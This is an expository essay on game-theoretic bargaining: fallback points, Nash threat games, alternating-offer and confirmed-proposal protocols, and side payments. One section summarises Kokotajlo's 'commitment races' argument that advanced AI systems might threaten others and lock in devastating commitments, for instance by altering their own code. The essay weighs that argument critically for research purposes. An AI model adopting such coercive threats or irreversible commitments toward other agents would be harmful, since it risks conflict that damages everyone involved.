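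Even when roles alternate, an agent usually knows its position by the time it negotiates. In the column position it gets 1 from Bach and 2 from Stravinsky, and its expected payoff before it learned its position no longer gives it a reason to accept the smaller payoff. It will follow the rule only if its developer fixed the rule in advance and the agent cannot revise it, or if it will meet the same opponents again and they will remember what it did.

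## What happens if talks fail: fallbacks, threats and early commitments

Every bargaining solution except the plain utilitarian rule needs a disagreement point, and the examples so far have mostly assumed (0, 0). When people divide money, someone usually fixes the fallback in advance. Housman (2025), in *The Bargaining Problem: John Nash's Mathematical Vision*, gives pairs of people four minutes to agree in writing on how to split $10 and a bag of chocolate. If they fail, person A gets $4 and person B gets nothing. If we ignore the chocolate and assume both care only about money, the Nash solution gives A $7 and B $3, which is each person's fallback plus half of the remaining $6.

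A game has no rule that fixes what happens if talks fail. To know their disagreement point, the two friends in Bach or Stravinsky would have to predict which of several equilibria they would play without an agreement, and they started negotiating because they could not predict this. *Hypothetical Bargaining and the Equilibrium Selection Problem in Non-Cooperative Games* (Radzvilas, 2016) raises this objection to the idea that players coordinate by imagining a negotiation. Any equilibrium could serve as the fallback, so choosing one is the original selection problem again.

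The choice of disagreement point, the outcome if talks fail, can determine what the players agree to. In an example from Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), two players can each claim an asset or defer. A lone claimant gets the asset, worth 99, and the other player gets 0. If both claim it, each loses 1, and if both defer, each gets 0. In each of the two pure equilibria, one player claims and the other defers, which Myerson interprets as a social understanding about who owns the asset. In the mixed equilibrium, each player claims it 99% of the time and expects 0. With that as the fallback, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for the asset. But if the fallback is that player 1 claims and player 2 defers, player 1 effectively owns the asset before the talks begin, and there is nothing to negotiate.

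### Candidates for the fallback

Security levels can be computed without predicting what the other player would do. They are (4/3, 2/3) in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky and (1, 1) in Chicken. However, a security level is what a player can count on against an opponent bent on harming it, which may be far from what would happen if talks failed. In Chicken, two drivers who both play safe get 3 each. *The Two Person Bargaining Problem* (Narahari, 2012) describes a setting in which security levels make sense as fallbacks. Before the talks, each player commits to a defensive plan, for use if it rejects the last offer itself, and an offensive plan, for use if the other player rejects it. A player who rejects the last offer then faces an opponent trying to hurt it, and gets its security level.

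Players who cannot commit in advance will presumably play some equilibrium if talks fail, and the mixed equilibrium is a natural guess when nothing favours either side. It gives the players no more than their security levels in Bach or Stravinsky, but 2.67 each in Chicken. However, a player in a mixed equilibrium is indifferent between its actions, so it has no reason to randomise with the required probabilities.

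A pessimist might set each player's fallback to their payoff in the equilibrium that is worst for them. This gives (2, 2) in the Stag Hunt and again gives the mixed equilibrium payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky. In Chicken, each driver gets 1 in their worst equilibrium, while the other driver gets 5. The fallback (1, 1) therefore combines payoffs from two different equilibria, which cannot happen together.

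The last candidate for the disagreement point is what the players expect to get if talks fail, such as (0, 0) when both friends are stubborn. This is closest to how an agent decides whether to sign, since the agent compares the offer with what it expects to get otherwise. But the two players may expect different outcomes, and then they have no common disagreement point.

### How far the fallback moves the agreement

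In the asymmetric game, a lottery that sends both friends to Bach with probability p gives them (2 + 2p, 2 − p). Suppose they replace the fallback (0, 0) with the security levels, (4/3, 2/3). The egalitarian solution now requires 2 + 2p − 4/3 = 2 − p − 2/3, so p = 2/9 and the payoffs move from (2, 2) to (22/9, 16/9). The Nash solution stays at (3, 1.5).

If the fallback is (d₁, d₂), maximising the product of gains gives p = 1/2 + (d₁ − 2d₂)/4, as long as that is between 0 and 1. On this frontier the row player gains 2 for every 1 that the column player loses, so p doesn't change if the row player's fallback improves by twice as much as the column player's. The move from (0, 0) to (4/3, 2/3) has that ratio, so p stays at 1/2.

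Now suppose there is no outing if talks fail. The row player spends the evening with a book, which is worth 1, and the column player gets 0. The fallback is (1, 0), so p rises to 3/4 and the Nash solution moves to (3.5, 1.25).

| Fallback | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0): each goes to his or her favourite | (3, 1.5) | (3, 1.5) | (2, 2) |
| (4/3, 2/3): security levels, or mixed equilibrium | (3, 1.5) | (3, 1.5) | (2.44, 1.78) |
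| (1, 0): no outing, and the row player has a book | (3.5, 1.25) | (3.14, 1.43) | (2.67, 1.67) |

Without lotteries, a small change in the fallback can have a large effect on which equilibrium is chosen. One of Radzvilas's games has three efficient equilibria, with payoffs (17, 2), (2, 17) and (5, 5), and a safe one with payoffs (1, 1). If the fallback is (1, 1), the product of the players' gains is 16 at all three efficient equilibria, so the Nash solution does not choose between them. If the fallback is (0, 0), the lopsided equilibria have the larger product, 34 against 25. If it is (1.1, 1.1), the equal equilibrium has the largest product.

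Agents can therefore agree on a bargaining rule and still fail to coordinate. Suppose both friends use the Nash solution and a public random number between 0 and 1, but the row player takes the fallback to be (1, 0) and the column player takes it to be (0, 0). The row player then goes to Bach if the number is below 0.75, but the column player does so only if it is below 0.5, so they end up at different concerts a quarter of the time.

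Spreading the talks over time does not remove the difficulty. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) studies players who take turns making offers and, in each period without an agreement, play a game that determines their payoffs for that period. If the players are patient enough, the negotiation can itself have several equilibria, some of which involve delay even though the players are fully rational and fully informed. For other games, the model has a single equilibrium, in which they agree immediately.

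### Nash's model of threats

Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his earlier theory to let players set the fallback themselves by threatening each other. Each player first chooses a threat, a strategy for the base game that it must carry out if talks fail. The payoffs from carrying out both threats are the disagreement point, and the players then reach the Nash solution for that point. Because both expect to agree, each judges a threat only by its effect on the agreement. Narahari calls a pair of threats rational if neither player could get a better agreement by changing only its own threat. Such a pair is an equilibrium of a "threat game" played before the bargaining.

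In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the formula for p shows what each player should threaten. The row player wants d₁ − 2d₂ to be as high as possible, and the column player wants it to be as low as possible. If the column player threatens Bach, d₁ − 2d₂ is 2 when the row player threatens Bach and 0 when the row player threatens Stravinsky. If the column player threatens Stravinsky, the values are 0 and −2. The row player should therefore threaten Bach in either case, and by the same reasoning the column player should threaten Stravinsky. The fallback is then (0, 0) and the agreement is (3, 1.5), so for this game Nash's model gives the disagreement point that the previous section assumed.

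Threats can also be far more destructive than anything the players would otherwise do. Narahari works through a game from Myerson's textbook in which payoffs are in money and the players can pay each other.

| Threat example | a₂ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 10, 0 | −5, 1 |
| b₁ | 0, −5 | 0, 10 |

The two players can earn at most 10 together. The Nash solution gives the player with the higher fallback payoff 5 plus half the difference between their fallback payoffs, and the other player 5 minus that amount. Player 2 always does better with b₂, so the fallback payoffs depend only on what player 1 would do if talks fail.

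| Source of the fallback | Fallback | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (b₁, b₂) | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |
| Security levels | (0, 1) | (4.5, 5.5) |
| Rational threats (a₁, b₂) | (−5, 1) | (2, 8) |

By threatening a₁, player 1 lowers its own fallback payoff by 5 but player 2's by 9, which raises player 1's share of the agreement from 0 to 2.

If the talks fail, player 1 will not want to carry out this threat, because a₁ would give it −5 and b₁ would give it 0. A player 2 who understands this can refuse to pay and wait for player 1 to back down. Nash's model rules this out by assuming that players must carry out the threats they have made. Narahari therefore treats the theory as suitable only where players can commit in advance to what they will do after a breakdown, and where a breakdown is very unlikely. Where they cannot commit, he recommends the equilibrium fallback, which here leaves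 player 1 with nothing.

Even credible threats may benefit nobody. In Chicken, each driver's rational threat is to dare. The fallback is then a crash, and the agreement is a fair coin toss between the two pure equilibria, which gives each driver an expected payoff of 3. Any other fallback that treats the drivers alike would lead to the same agreement, so the threats only make failure worse. If talks break down with probability f, each driver expects 3 − 12f. When f exceeds 1/36, this is less than the 2.67 they would each expect from playing the mixed equilibrium without negotiating.

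The fallback can also be derived in other ways. According to Vartiainen (2007), Kalai and Rosenthal showed in 1978 that when players choose the disagreement point noncooperatively and a fixed, suitably well-behaved arbitration scheme then settles the dispute, the game has a unique equilibrium outcome. Vartiainen uses axioms to select the agreement and the fallback together, which yields the pair with the largest product of gains. In Chicken, that pair is again the fair coin toss and the crash. The crash may be harmless as a reference point for measuring gains, but it is a bad plan for what to do when talks fail.

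### When each driver expects the other to swerve

Nash's drivers never crash because they both know that they will agree. Suppose instead that neither driver has committed to anything and each has only an opinion about what the other will do if the talks fail. If a driver thinks the other will swerve with probability s, daring is worth 5s − 9(1 − s) = 14s − 9. The fair lottery is worth 3, so a driver who is more than 6/7 sure that the other will swerve refuses it.

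If both drivers are that sure, both refuse, both dare, and both get −9.

This can happen even when both drivers are reasonable. A driver who has seen nine out of ten opponents swerve might take s to be 0.9 and expect 3.6 from daring. Two such drivers would need a total of 7.2 to accept a deal, but no outcome totals more than 6, so even an unequal lottery could not satisfy both. Now suppose only one driver is this confident, and the other thinks their opponent is equally likely to dare or swerve. The less confident driver would swerve if the talks failed and expect 2. The two drivers then need only 5.6, which leaves room for a deal such as (3.8, 2.2). A driver benefits from being the only confident one, so each has a reason to appear confident whether they are or not.

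A driver who sees the other turn down a fair lottery should become less sure that the other will swerve. If that probability, s, falls below 5/6, swerving becomes the better choice. But a bluffing opponent would refuse too, and a driver who thinks the other is bluffing will not change its mind. Making the crash worse helps only partly. If each driver lost 99 in a crash instead of 9, each would have to be about 98% sure that the other would swerve before refusing the lottery. Fewer pairs would fail to agree, but a crash would be eleven times as bad.

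### Commitments that collide

A driver in Chicken can try to make the other swerve by committing to go straight. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asks which of two dynamite trucks will back up when they meet on a road wide enough for one. He argues that there is usually a range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. Whatever deal they reach within this range, at least one side would have settled for less, and the other side knows it. Logic alone therefore can't determine which deal they reach. The outcome depends on tactics, and Schelling's central tactic is a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". An army that burns the bridges behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has no reason to try to force it back. Similarly, if one driver in Chicken visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other can only swerve and get 1 or go straight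 and get −9.

Myerson recounts that the cooperative theory of the 1950s took the ability to make commitments for granted, and that Schelling's book helped persuade Harsanyi and Selten to study how people commit themselves. Committing early works only if the other side sees the commitment in time and has not already made its own.

Vincent Crawford published a formal model of this in 1982, and Dutta (2012) summarises it in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*. Two players announce demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than is available, each player then chooses whether to stick to its own demand or accept the other's offer. Backing down lowers a player's payoff, and each player learns by how much only after announcing its demand.

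A simple example shows how this leads to waste. Two players can split 100 equally, or either can try to commit to a demand of 70. Each attempt has a 30% chance of succeeding, and a player whose attempt fails can still settle for 50. If only one player tries, that player expects 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 50 = 56 and the other expects 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 50 = 44. If both try, there is a 9% chance that both commit and get nothing, and each expects 45.5. Each player therefore does better by trying, whether the other doesn't try (56 against 50) or does (45.5 against 44). But when both try, each expects less than the 50 they would get from an equal split, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If attempts succeed half the time instead, a player whose opponent is trying does better not to try (40 against 37.5). The game then has the structure of Chicken, and the players have to settle which of them will try to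 commit.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) add a cost for attempting a commitment. In the example with a 30% chance, a player would have a reason not to attempt one when the other player does only if the cost exceeded 1.5. Dutta also cites Li (2010) as suggesting that the inefficiency may depend on whether players choose their demands and commitments at the same time or one after the other.

In Dutta's own model, each player knows how much the other would lose by backing down, and larger concessions bring larger losses. For example, a union leader may lose her job if she settles for less than she publicly demanded. In every pure-strategy equilibrium, the players' demands are compatible, so nothing is wasted. If each player loses 1 for every unit it concedes, either can end up with anything from a third to two-thirds of the total. If player 1 instead loses 3 per unit while player 2 still loses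 1, player 1 gets between 60% and 80%. A player is therefore better off when backing down would hurt it more, as Schelling said.

But an extreme demand also strengthens the other side's commitment. Suppose each player loses 1 for every unit it concedes from its demand, and player 2 expects player 1 to demand 80 out of 100. Player 2 can then demand 45. The demands exceed the total by 25, so player 2 would get 20 − 25 = −5 by backing down, which is less than the 0 it gets from an impasse. Player 1 would get 55 − 25 = 30 by backing down, so it concedes. If player 1 had demanded less, player 2 would have lost less by backing down, and its threat to hold out would have been weaker.

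So the danger comes mainly from commitments that players make without knowing each other's position.

### Commitment races

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) gives roughly the following argument that advanced AI systems could have strong reasons to make this kind of commitment.

1. A consequentialist agent, in his sense, chooses its actions entirely by their expected consequences. It does not care how its options arose, for example whether someone else's malice created them.
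2. Such an agent will threaten others whenever it expects them to give in without retaliating.
3. It will also give in to credible threats itself, unless the damage to its reputation would cost it more.
4. An agent that commits first can therefore largely control agents that commit later.
5. So each agent has a reason to commit early, before it has learned much about the others or thought hard about bargaining.
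6. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other can lock in an outcome that is disastrous for all of them.

The third step needs the most defence, because people often refuse to give in. A child who hands over lunch money invites more bullying, so even a purely calculating child might hold out. Kokotajlo accepts that reputation usually dominates when the stakes are low, but thinks it may not when they are high enough. In the fourth step, whether a commitment comes "first" depends on whether the other agent has learned about it by the time that agent makes its choice, not on clock time. An agent that can predict another's future commitment is therefore already in the weaker position.

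For the fifth step, he draws a comparison with the centipede game, in which two players take turns either taking the larger share of a growing pot or letting it grow. Both benefit from waiting, but each does better by moving just before the other. He also uses this to answer the objection that intelligent agents would never make such reckless commitments. They might well see the danger eventually, but they are under pressure to commit before they have thought it through.

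In his example of the last step, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and end up at war. Their standards can be close. When the friends in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky cannot choose Bach more than half the time, the Nash solution gives the row player 3 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the column player about 1.71. If each insists on that much, they miss an agreement by only about 0.21 in the column player's payoff.

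Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, which counts against the argument. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could make a devastating commitment just by altering its own code, that others might find the commitment easier to believe, and that some AI systems might be hard to retaliate against. These are reasons to take the possibility seriously, but they aren't evidence that it will happen. He described his claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, though in 2020 he added that he considered the problem one of the most important to think about.

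### Conditional commitments and refusing to pay

An agent is under less pressure to commit first if it can make its commitment depend on the other agent's. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) considers agents that can verify each other's decision procedures, perhaps by reading source code. It notes that this makes aggressive commitments more credible, and so more tempting, but also lets agents verify cooperative ones.

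In Chicken, a driver could run a program that follows a public coin toss if the other driver's program will do the same. Two such programs get 3 each on average. If the other program always dares, swerving gives it 5, while daring gives both drivers −9. The conditional program could instead swerve with some probability w. The aggressive program's expected payoff is then 14w − 9, which is less than the 3 it could get from the coin toss whenever w is below 6/7. The conditional program can thus swerve most of the time without giving anyone a reason to choose unconditional daring, but if it meets such a program anyway, they crash at least one time in seven. Macé and colleagues use a kind of safe Pareto improvement to limit the losses from incompatible demands, provided that the agents commit independently and find each other's commitments perfectly credible.

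A related reply is that agents should refuse to reward threats. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each have $10,000, and Alice can destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to herself of $500. She threatens to do it unless he sends her $1,000. Bob can safely refuse if Alice cares only about money and they will never meet again, because carrying out the threat would only lose her $500. Now suppose she builds a machine that will carry out the threat automatically if he refuses. Bob would then expect to save money by paying if he thinks the machine is more than 10% likely to work. But Alice gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $500 if he refuses, so the machine is worth building only if she thinks he is more than one-third likely to pay. If she can predict how he will respond, he can deter her by refusing a little more than two-thirds of the time.

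Schelling gives examples of institutions that make refusal credible. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. With a secret ballot, voters cannot prove how they voted, so nobody can effectively punish them for voting the wrong way.

However, refusal deters only those who learn of it before they commit. If Alice builds her machine before she knows Bob's policy, both lose. Bob therefore has to establish his policy before she commits, so he is also racing to move first.

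The agents also have to agree on what counts as a threat. Alice's demand is an easy case because she would gain nothing from the destruction. But Schelling points out that even an ordinary offer to sell rests on the threat of "no sale". To distinguish threats from ordinary offers, the agents need some view of how each side would have behaved if it had not been trying to influence the other, and negotiators dispute this. In a pay dispute described in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, the union argues that a pay cut breaks the company's long-standing policy of decent pay. The management replies that the normal state of affairs is a profitable company, and that pay should fall in a declining industry. If both sides have resolved never to give in to threats, and the union sees the pay cut as a threat while the management sees a strike as one, both will consider themselves bound to refuse.

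## Binding agreements about how to play

A binding agreement can commit the players to any joint strategy in the base game, even one that is not an equilibrium. Software agents might bind themselves by running programs that read each other's code. Even when agreements can be enforced, the players must still choose one, and their choice depends partly on the rules of the talks, such as who speaks first and whose consent ends them.

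### Taking turns to make offers

Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) models the negotiation itself, which Nash's solution leaves out. Two players have to divide a total of 1 between them. Player 1 proposes a division, which player 2 accepts or refuses. If player 2 refuses, player 2 makes a proposal one period later, and they keep alternating until one of them accepts. Each period of delay multiplies the value of a share by d, a discount factor between 0 and 1.

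Rubinstein looked for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is a best reply to the other's at every point the talks could reach, including points they never reach. This rules out empty threats, such as a threat to refuse an offer the player would in fact accept.

Suppose that bargaining can continue indefinitely and that whoever proposes gets a share x. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer one period later and gets x then, which is worth dx now, where d is the discount factor. The responder therefore accepts no less than dx, and the proposer offers exactly that. The shares must add up to 1, so x + dx = 1 and x = 1/(1 + d). If d is 0.9, the players agree immediately, and the first proposer gets about 0.53 and the other player 0.47.

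This derivation assumes that every proposer gets the same share, but no other equilibrium exists even without that assumption. Let M be the most and m the least that a first proposer gets in any equilibrium. A responder never needs more than dM to accept, so m is at least 1 − dM. A responder never accepts less than dm, so M is at most 1 − dm. Both conditions hold only if M and m equal 1/(1 + d).

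*Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (Goranko and Turrini, 2013) gives the general formula for players who are not equally patient. The first proposer gets (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂), where d₁ is the first proposer's discount factor and d₂ is the other player's. If d₁ is 0.9 and d₂ is 0.8, the first proposer gets 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71. If the less patient player goes first, it gets only about 0.36, so patience matters much more than the first move in this example.

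### From alternating offers to the Nash solution

As the delay between offers shrinks toward zero, the discount factor approaches 1 and the advantage of going first disappears. Equally patient players then approach an equal split, which is the Nash solution when both fallbacks are zero.

The same holds when the payoffs do not add up to a fixed total. Suppose player 1 always proposes the payoffs (x₁, x₂) and player 2 always proposes (y₁, y₂). Each proposal leaves the responder indifferent between accepting and waiting, so x₂ = dy₂ and y₁ = dx₁. Therefore x₁x₂ = dx₁y₂ = y₁y₂, so both proposals have the same product of payoffs. The pair with the largest product lies between them on the frontier, and both proposals converge to it as d approaches 1.

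In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky with d = 0.9, the row player would propose a lottery that sends both friends to Bach with probability 0.58, and the column player would propose 0.42. With shorter delays, both proposals approach the Nash solution, a fair coin toss.

Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky pointed out in 1986 that the right disagreement point depends on why the players are in a hurry. If they fear that the talks may break down by accident, the disagreement point is what they would get after a breakdown. If they only dislike waiting, it is what they get while the talks continue. In the second case, an outside offer that a player could take at any time matters only if it is better than what the player would get from the talks.

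The more patient player keeps an advantage even when offers come very quickly. If the players with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8 keep the same rates of impatience while the time between offers shrinks toward zero, the more patient one's share approaches about 0.68, whoever makes the first offer. This is a weighted Nash solution whose weights come from impatience, which few people would regard as a measure of what anyone deserves.

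### Confirming a pair of strategies

The players in Rubinstein's model propose complete divisions. In a game, a complete proposal would specify both players' strategies. In *Non-cooperative games with chained confirmed proposals*, Attanasi, García-Gallego and colleagues (2010) instead let each player propose only its own strategy.

1. Player 1 names a strategy that it might play.
2. Player 2 names a strategy in reply.
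3. Player 1 either repeats its strategy, which confirms the pair and ends the talks, or names a different one.
4. If player 1 has changed its strategy, player 2 now has the same choice. It can repeat its own last strategy, which confirms the new pair, or change it.
5. They carry on in this way until one of them repeats itself.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leads to cooperation. Suppose the row player opens with "cooperate" and the column player replies "cooperate". The row player can confirm and get 3. It might prefer to switch to "defect" and get 4, but the switch does not take effect until somebody confirms it, and the column player would answer "defect". The row player would then have to confirm mutual defection and get 1, because if it returned to "cooperate", the column player could confirm its own "defect" and get 4. So the row player confirms cooperation.

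The column player has no better reply to the opening either. If it answers "defect", the row player switches to "defect" too, and both end up with 1. If the row player opens with "defect", the column player replies with "defect". In the unique equilibrium, both therefore cooperate, and they settle on this at the third step, the earliest possible. Neither player gains from defecting under this protocol because the other always sees the defection in time to respond.

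In Bach or Stravinsky, the player who speaks second does better. If the row player opens with "Bach", the column player replies "Stravinsky". Repeating "Bach" would then confirm that pair and send the friends to different concerts, so the row player has to switch to "Stravinsky", which the column player confirms. Opening with "Stravinsky" doesn't help the row player either. The column player replies "Bach", and after three switches they again end up at Stravinsky.

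This reverses the usual advantage of committing first, because under these rules a player who repeats itself ends the talks rather than showing determination, as it would in ordinary talks. The friends still have to settle who speaks first. If they toss a fair coin for it, each expects a payoff of 2.5, the same as if they had tossed the coin to choose the concert.

### An entrant who would rather not negotiate

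The third example is the Entry Game, in which a firm decides whether to enter a market and the incumbent decides whether to accommodate it or fight a price war. These payoffs have the required ordering, with the entrant's listed first.

| Entry Game | Accommodate | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | 2, 2 | −1, −1 |
| Stay out | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |

Without talks, the entrant joins the market and the incumbent accommodates it, since a price war would then cost the incumbent 3. In the confirmed-proposals protocol, the incumbent answers "enter" with "fight". The entrant would get −1 by confirming that pair, so it switches to "stay out", and the incumbent confirms. The threat to fight is empty in the base game, but it works here because the incumbent makes it before the entrant has joined the market. The entrant also gets 0 if it opens with "stay out".

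But an entrant who understands this will not sign. *Bargaining over Strategies of Non-Cooperative Games* (Attanasi, García-Gallego and colleagues, 2015) adds the condition that an agreement takes effect only if it gives each player at least what it would get by playing the base game directly. The entrant gets 2 from direct play and 0 from the agreement, so the firms play directly and the entrant enters. It therefore stays out only if something compels it to accept the outcome of the talks.

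The same condition matters in Chicken. The protocol leads both drivers to swerve, for 3 each. A driver who expects to dare while the other swerves if there is no agreement expects 5, and will refuse to sign. If both drivers instead expect the mixed equilibrium, worth 2.67 each, both will sign. Whether players accept a voluntary agreement therefore depends on what they expect to happen without one, which is the question discussed in the previous section.

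### What the result depends on

The 2010 model assumes that players are patient, meaning that they don't care when they agree, and that their ranking of agreements does not change over time. It also assumes that every agreement is at least as good as arguing forever. The most important assumption, based on weak dominance, is that a player who can confirm a pair does so whenever this gives it at least as much as the best outcome it could reach by continuing.

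The argument needs a rule like this because the talks have no last period from which to reason backwards, and a patient player who could confirm its favourite outcome now loses nothing by confirming it later. Weak dominance makes the player confirm the outcome now. Patience matters less in these examples. Attanasi and colleagues find that if players prefer to reach the same agreement sooner, some of the longer routes to an agreement disappear but the payoffs stay the same.

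Two general results also hold for two players with finitely many strategies. Any equilibrium agreement is weakly efficient, meaning that no other pair of strategies is better for both players. If neither player is indifferent between any two outcomes, the agreement is unique once we know who goes first. The comparison covers only pairs of pure strategies, so the friends cannot agree on a coin toss between concerts unless the game includes it as an option.

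There may also be no agreement. In one of their games, the only equilibrium is mixed and gives each player 1.5. Each pair of pure strategies gives one of the players 1 or less, so that player always prefers to continue, and the proposals cycle through the same four steps forever. According to the 2015 paper, an earlier laboratory experiment on the Prisoner's Dilemma supported the prediction of cooperation. That was the easy case because both players prefer cooperation to what they would get without talks.

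### When both players have to confirm

In that protocol, one player's repetition binds both. Most contracts require both parties to sign, and Gavan (2025), in *Negotiated Binding Agreements*, finds that this requirement can make a large difference. In his model, all players simultaneously propose their own actions in each round. When everyone repeats their proposal from the previous round, the proposals become binding. Delay doesn't reduce anyone's payoff, and everyone knows everyone's payoffs. Players can only plan to propose actions that they would agree to at some point in the talks, so nobody can threaten an action they would never agree to.

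For two players, Gavan describes exactly which joint actions can come out of these talks. Each player must have a "punishment", an agreement that the talks move to if that player departs from the expected proposals. The punishments have to satisfy two conditions:

- A player facing its own punishment is already playing a best response in the base game, so it cannot gain by resisting.
- Each player does at least as well in the other's punishment as in its own, so it is willing to carry the other's out.

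An agreement is then possible if it gives each player at least its own punishment payoff.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection can serve as the punishment for both players, so mutual cooperation is a possible agreement. Mutual defection is also possible, because if each player correctly expects the other to keep proposing "defect" whatever happens, neither has a reason to propose "cooperate". Gavan's conditions rule out only agreements in which one player cooperates alone, since that player would get 0 and can secure 1.

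The same conditions do little to narrow the choice of equilibrium in the other games. In the Stag Hunt, the players may agree to hunt hares. In Bach or Stravinsky, they may agree on either concert, and in Chicken, they may agree on anything except a crash. In general, every pure equilibrium of the base game is a possible agreement, and so is any joint action that both players prefer to such an equilibrium.

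Some agreements are even worse for both players than not negotiating. In Gavan's leading example, two firms choose how much to produce. Suppose the price is 10 minus their total output, and each unit costs the first firm 4 and the second firm 2. Without talks, their equilibrium profits are about 1.8 and 11.1. With talks, they can reach any agreement that gives the first firm at least 0 and the second at least 4, the square of the difference in costs. In one such agreement, the firms produce 4 and 2 units, so the price is 4 and their profits are 0 and 4. Letting players walk away and play the base game directly would rule out this agreement, but not mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

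Side payments don't necessarily fix this. A player who gains from a better agreement could pay the other to accept it, but nobody has to offer a payment, and in Gavan's model players can be just as pessimistic about payments as about actions. Allowing players to change their plans jointly works better. Two players who both plan to defect would then switch to cooperation together. In some games, though, allowing joint changes leaves no stable agreement.

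Earlier models differ on whether binding agreements are efficient. Gavan notes that Ehud Kalai's 1981 protocol, in which a player can revise a proposal only once per period, allows only cooperation in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. In a 1989 model by V. Bhaskar, one of two competing sellers can confirm by leaving its price unchanged after seeing the other's, and only the monopoly price survives. These protocols and that of Attanasi and colleagues let a player react to a proposal before it takes effect, and in some of them one player can then complete the agreement alone. But when proposals are simultaneous and both players must sign, each can wait for the other indefinitely.

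Gavan's result is about which agreements are possible, and his model also allows efficient ones. Real negotiators who saw a better proposal would probably ask about it. But agents that infer nothing from an unexpected offer, perhaps because their developers never planned for one, could behave much like his pessimistic players.

### Paying for an action

Players can also change the base game's payoffs instead of agreeing on a joint strategy. *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (Goranko and Turrini, 2018) studies offers in which one player promises to pay another a certain amount if the other takes a named action. The offer binds only the player who makes it, so the other can still take any action. After the offers, the players play the game with its new payoffs.

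In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, suppose the row player promises to pay 2 if the column player cooperates.

| After the row player's offer | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 5 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The column player now does better by cooperating, whatever the row player does. The row player still prefers to defect, so each gets 2, which is already better than the 1 they would have got before. The column player can then make the same promise in return.

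| After both offers | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Defect | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now the better action for both, whatever the other does. The two payments cancel out, so each gets the original 3.

Here each offer benefited the player who made it, but this is not always so. In a second version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and mutual defection 3, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. To make the column player prefer cooperation, the row player would have to promise more than 3. It would then defect and keep less than 5 − 3 = 2, when it could get 3 without an offer, so neither player wants to go first. A conditional offer solves the problem. The row player promises slightly more than 3 on condition that the column player makes the same promise, and neither promise counts unless the column player accepts both.

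Conditional offers can also settle which equilibrium to play. Suppose the payoffs in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky are in money. The row player offers to pay 4 if the column player goes to Bach, on condition that the column player promises to pay 2.5 if the row player goes to Bach.

| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky after the exchange | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
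| Stravinsky | −4, 4 | 2, 2 |

Each friend now does better by going to Bach, whatever the other does. The row player pays the column player a net 1.5, which leaves each with 2.5. They don't need to flip a coin, and the column player gets more than from any concert in the original game.

This works because Bach yields the most money in total, so both friends can gain by choosing it and sharing the money. They still have to agree on how to split it. Goranko and Turrini show that if delay makes the payoffs worth less to the players, they choose the outcome with the largest total and divide it as the players in Rubinstein's bargaining model would. With a common discount factor of 0.9, the friend who makes the first offer would get 2.63 of the 5 and the other 2.37.

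That result requires each player to use a fixed standard for which offers to accept. It also assumes that nobody can withdraw an offer or leave the talks early. If players lose nothing by waiting, any division of the largest total is possible, including one that gives a player almost nothing.

Without fixed standards, the players may not even reach the highest total payoff. In one of their examples, the players could share 7 but settle for 3 each. Player 1 proposes (3, 3), and player 2 accepts because if it refused, player 1 would insist on 5, leaving player 2 with 2. Player 1 doesn't propose anything better because player 2 would then be the one to insist on 5. Like Gavan's players, each fears how the other would react to a change. A right to leave the talks guarantees each player at least the value of the original game, but Goranko and Turrini note that it does not guarantee an efficient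 agreement.

Whether players can reach an efficient outcome also depends on the form of their promises. Goranko and Turrini report that when players announce their promises simultaneously, Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie found that some games have no efficient outcome the players can sustain. Tore Ellingsen and Elena Paltseva let players propose contracts that include penalties as well as rewards and require the other player's signature. With these contracts, an efficient equilibrium always exists.

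All of this requires payoffs that one player can transfer to another. The prisoners in the original story, for example, cannot serve each other's sentences. Where payments are possible, players can misuse them, as Goranko and Turrini acknowledge by including bribery and collusion among their applications.

### Games that last several moves

In the games so far, the players negotiate once and then act. In longer games they may be able to negotiate again after every move, which changes what they lose if the first talks fail. Suppose two players will play the Prisoner's Dilemma twice and can sign a binding agreement before either round. If they fail to agree before the first round, both defect and get 1 each, but they can still agree to cooperate in the second and get 3 each. Their fallback in the first talks is therefore a total of 4 each, rather than the 2 they would get from defecting twice.

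De Jonge and Zhang turned this reasoning into a solution concept, the Negotiation Value, in *Strategic Negotiations for Extensive-Form Games* (2020). In outline, the calculation starts from the final positions of the game, where the payoffs are known, and works backwards. At each earlier position, the fallback is what the players would get if they failed to agree there, moved separately, and negotiated again at the next position. A bargaining solution then picks an agreement from all the joint plans available from that position onwards, and the agreement's payoffs become the value of the position.

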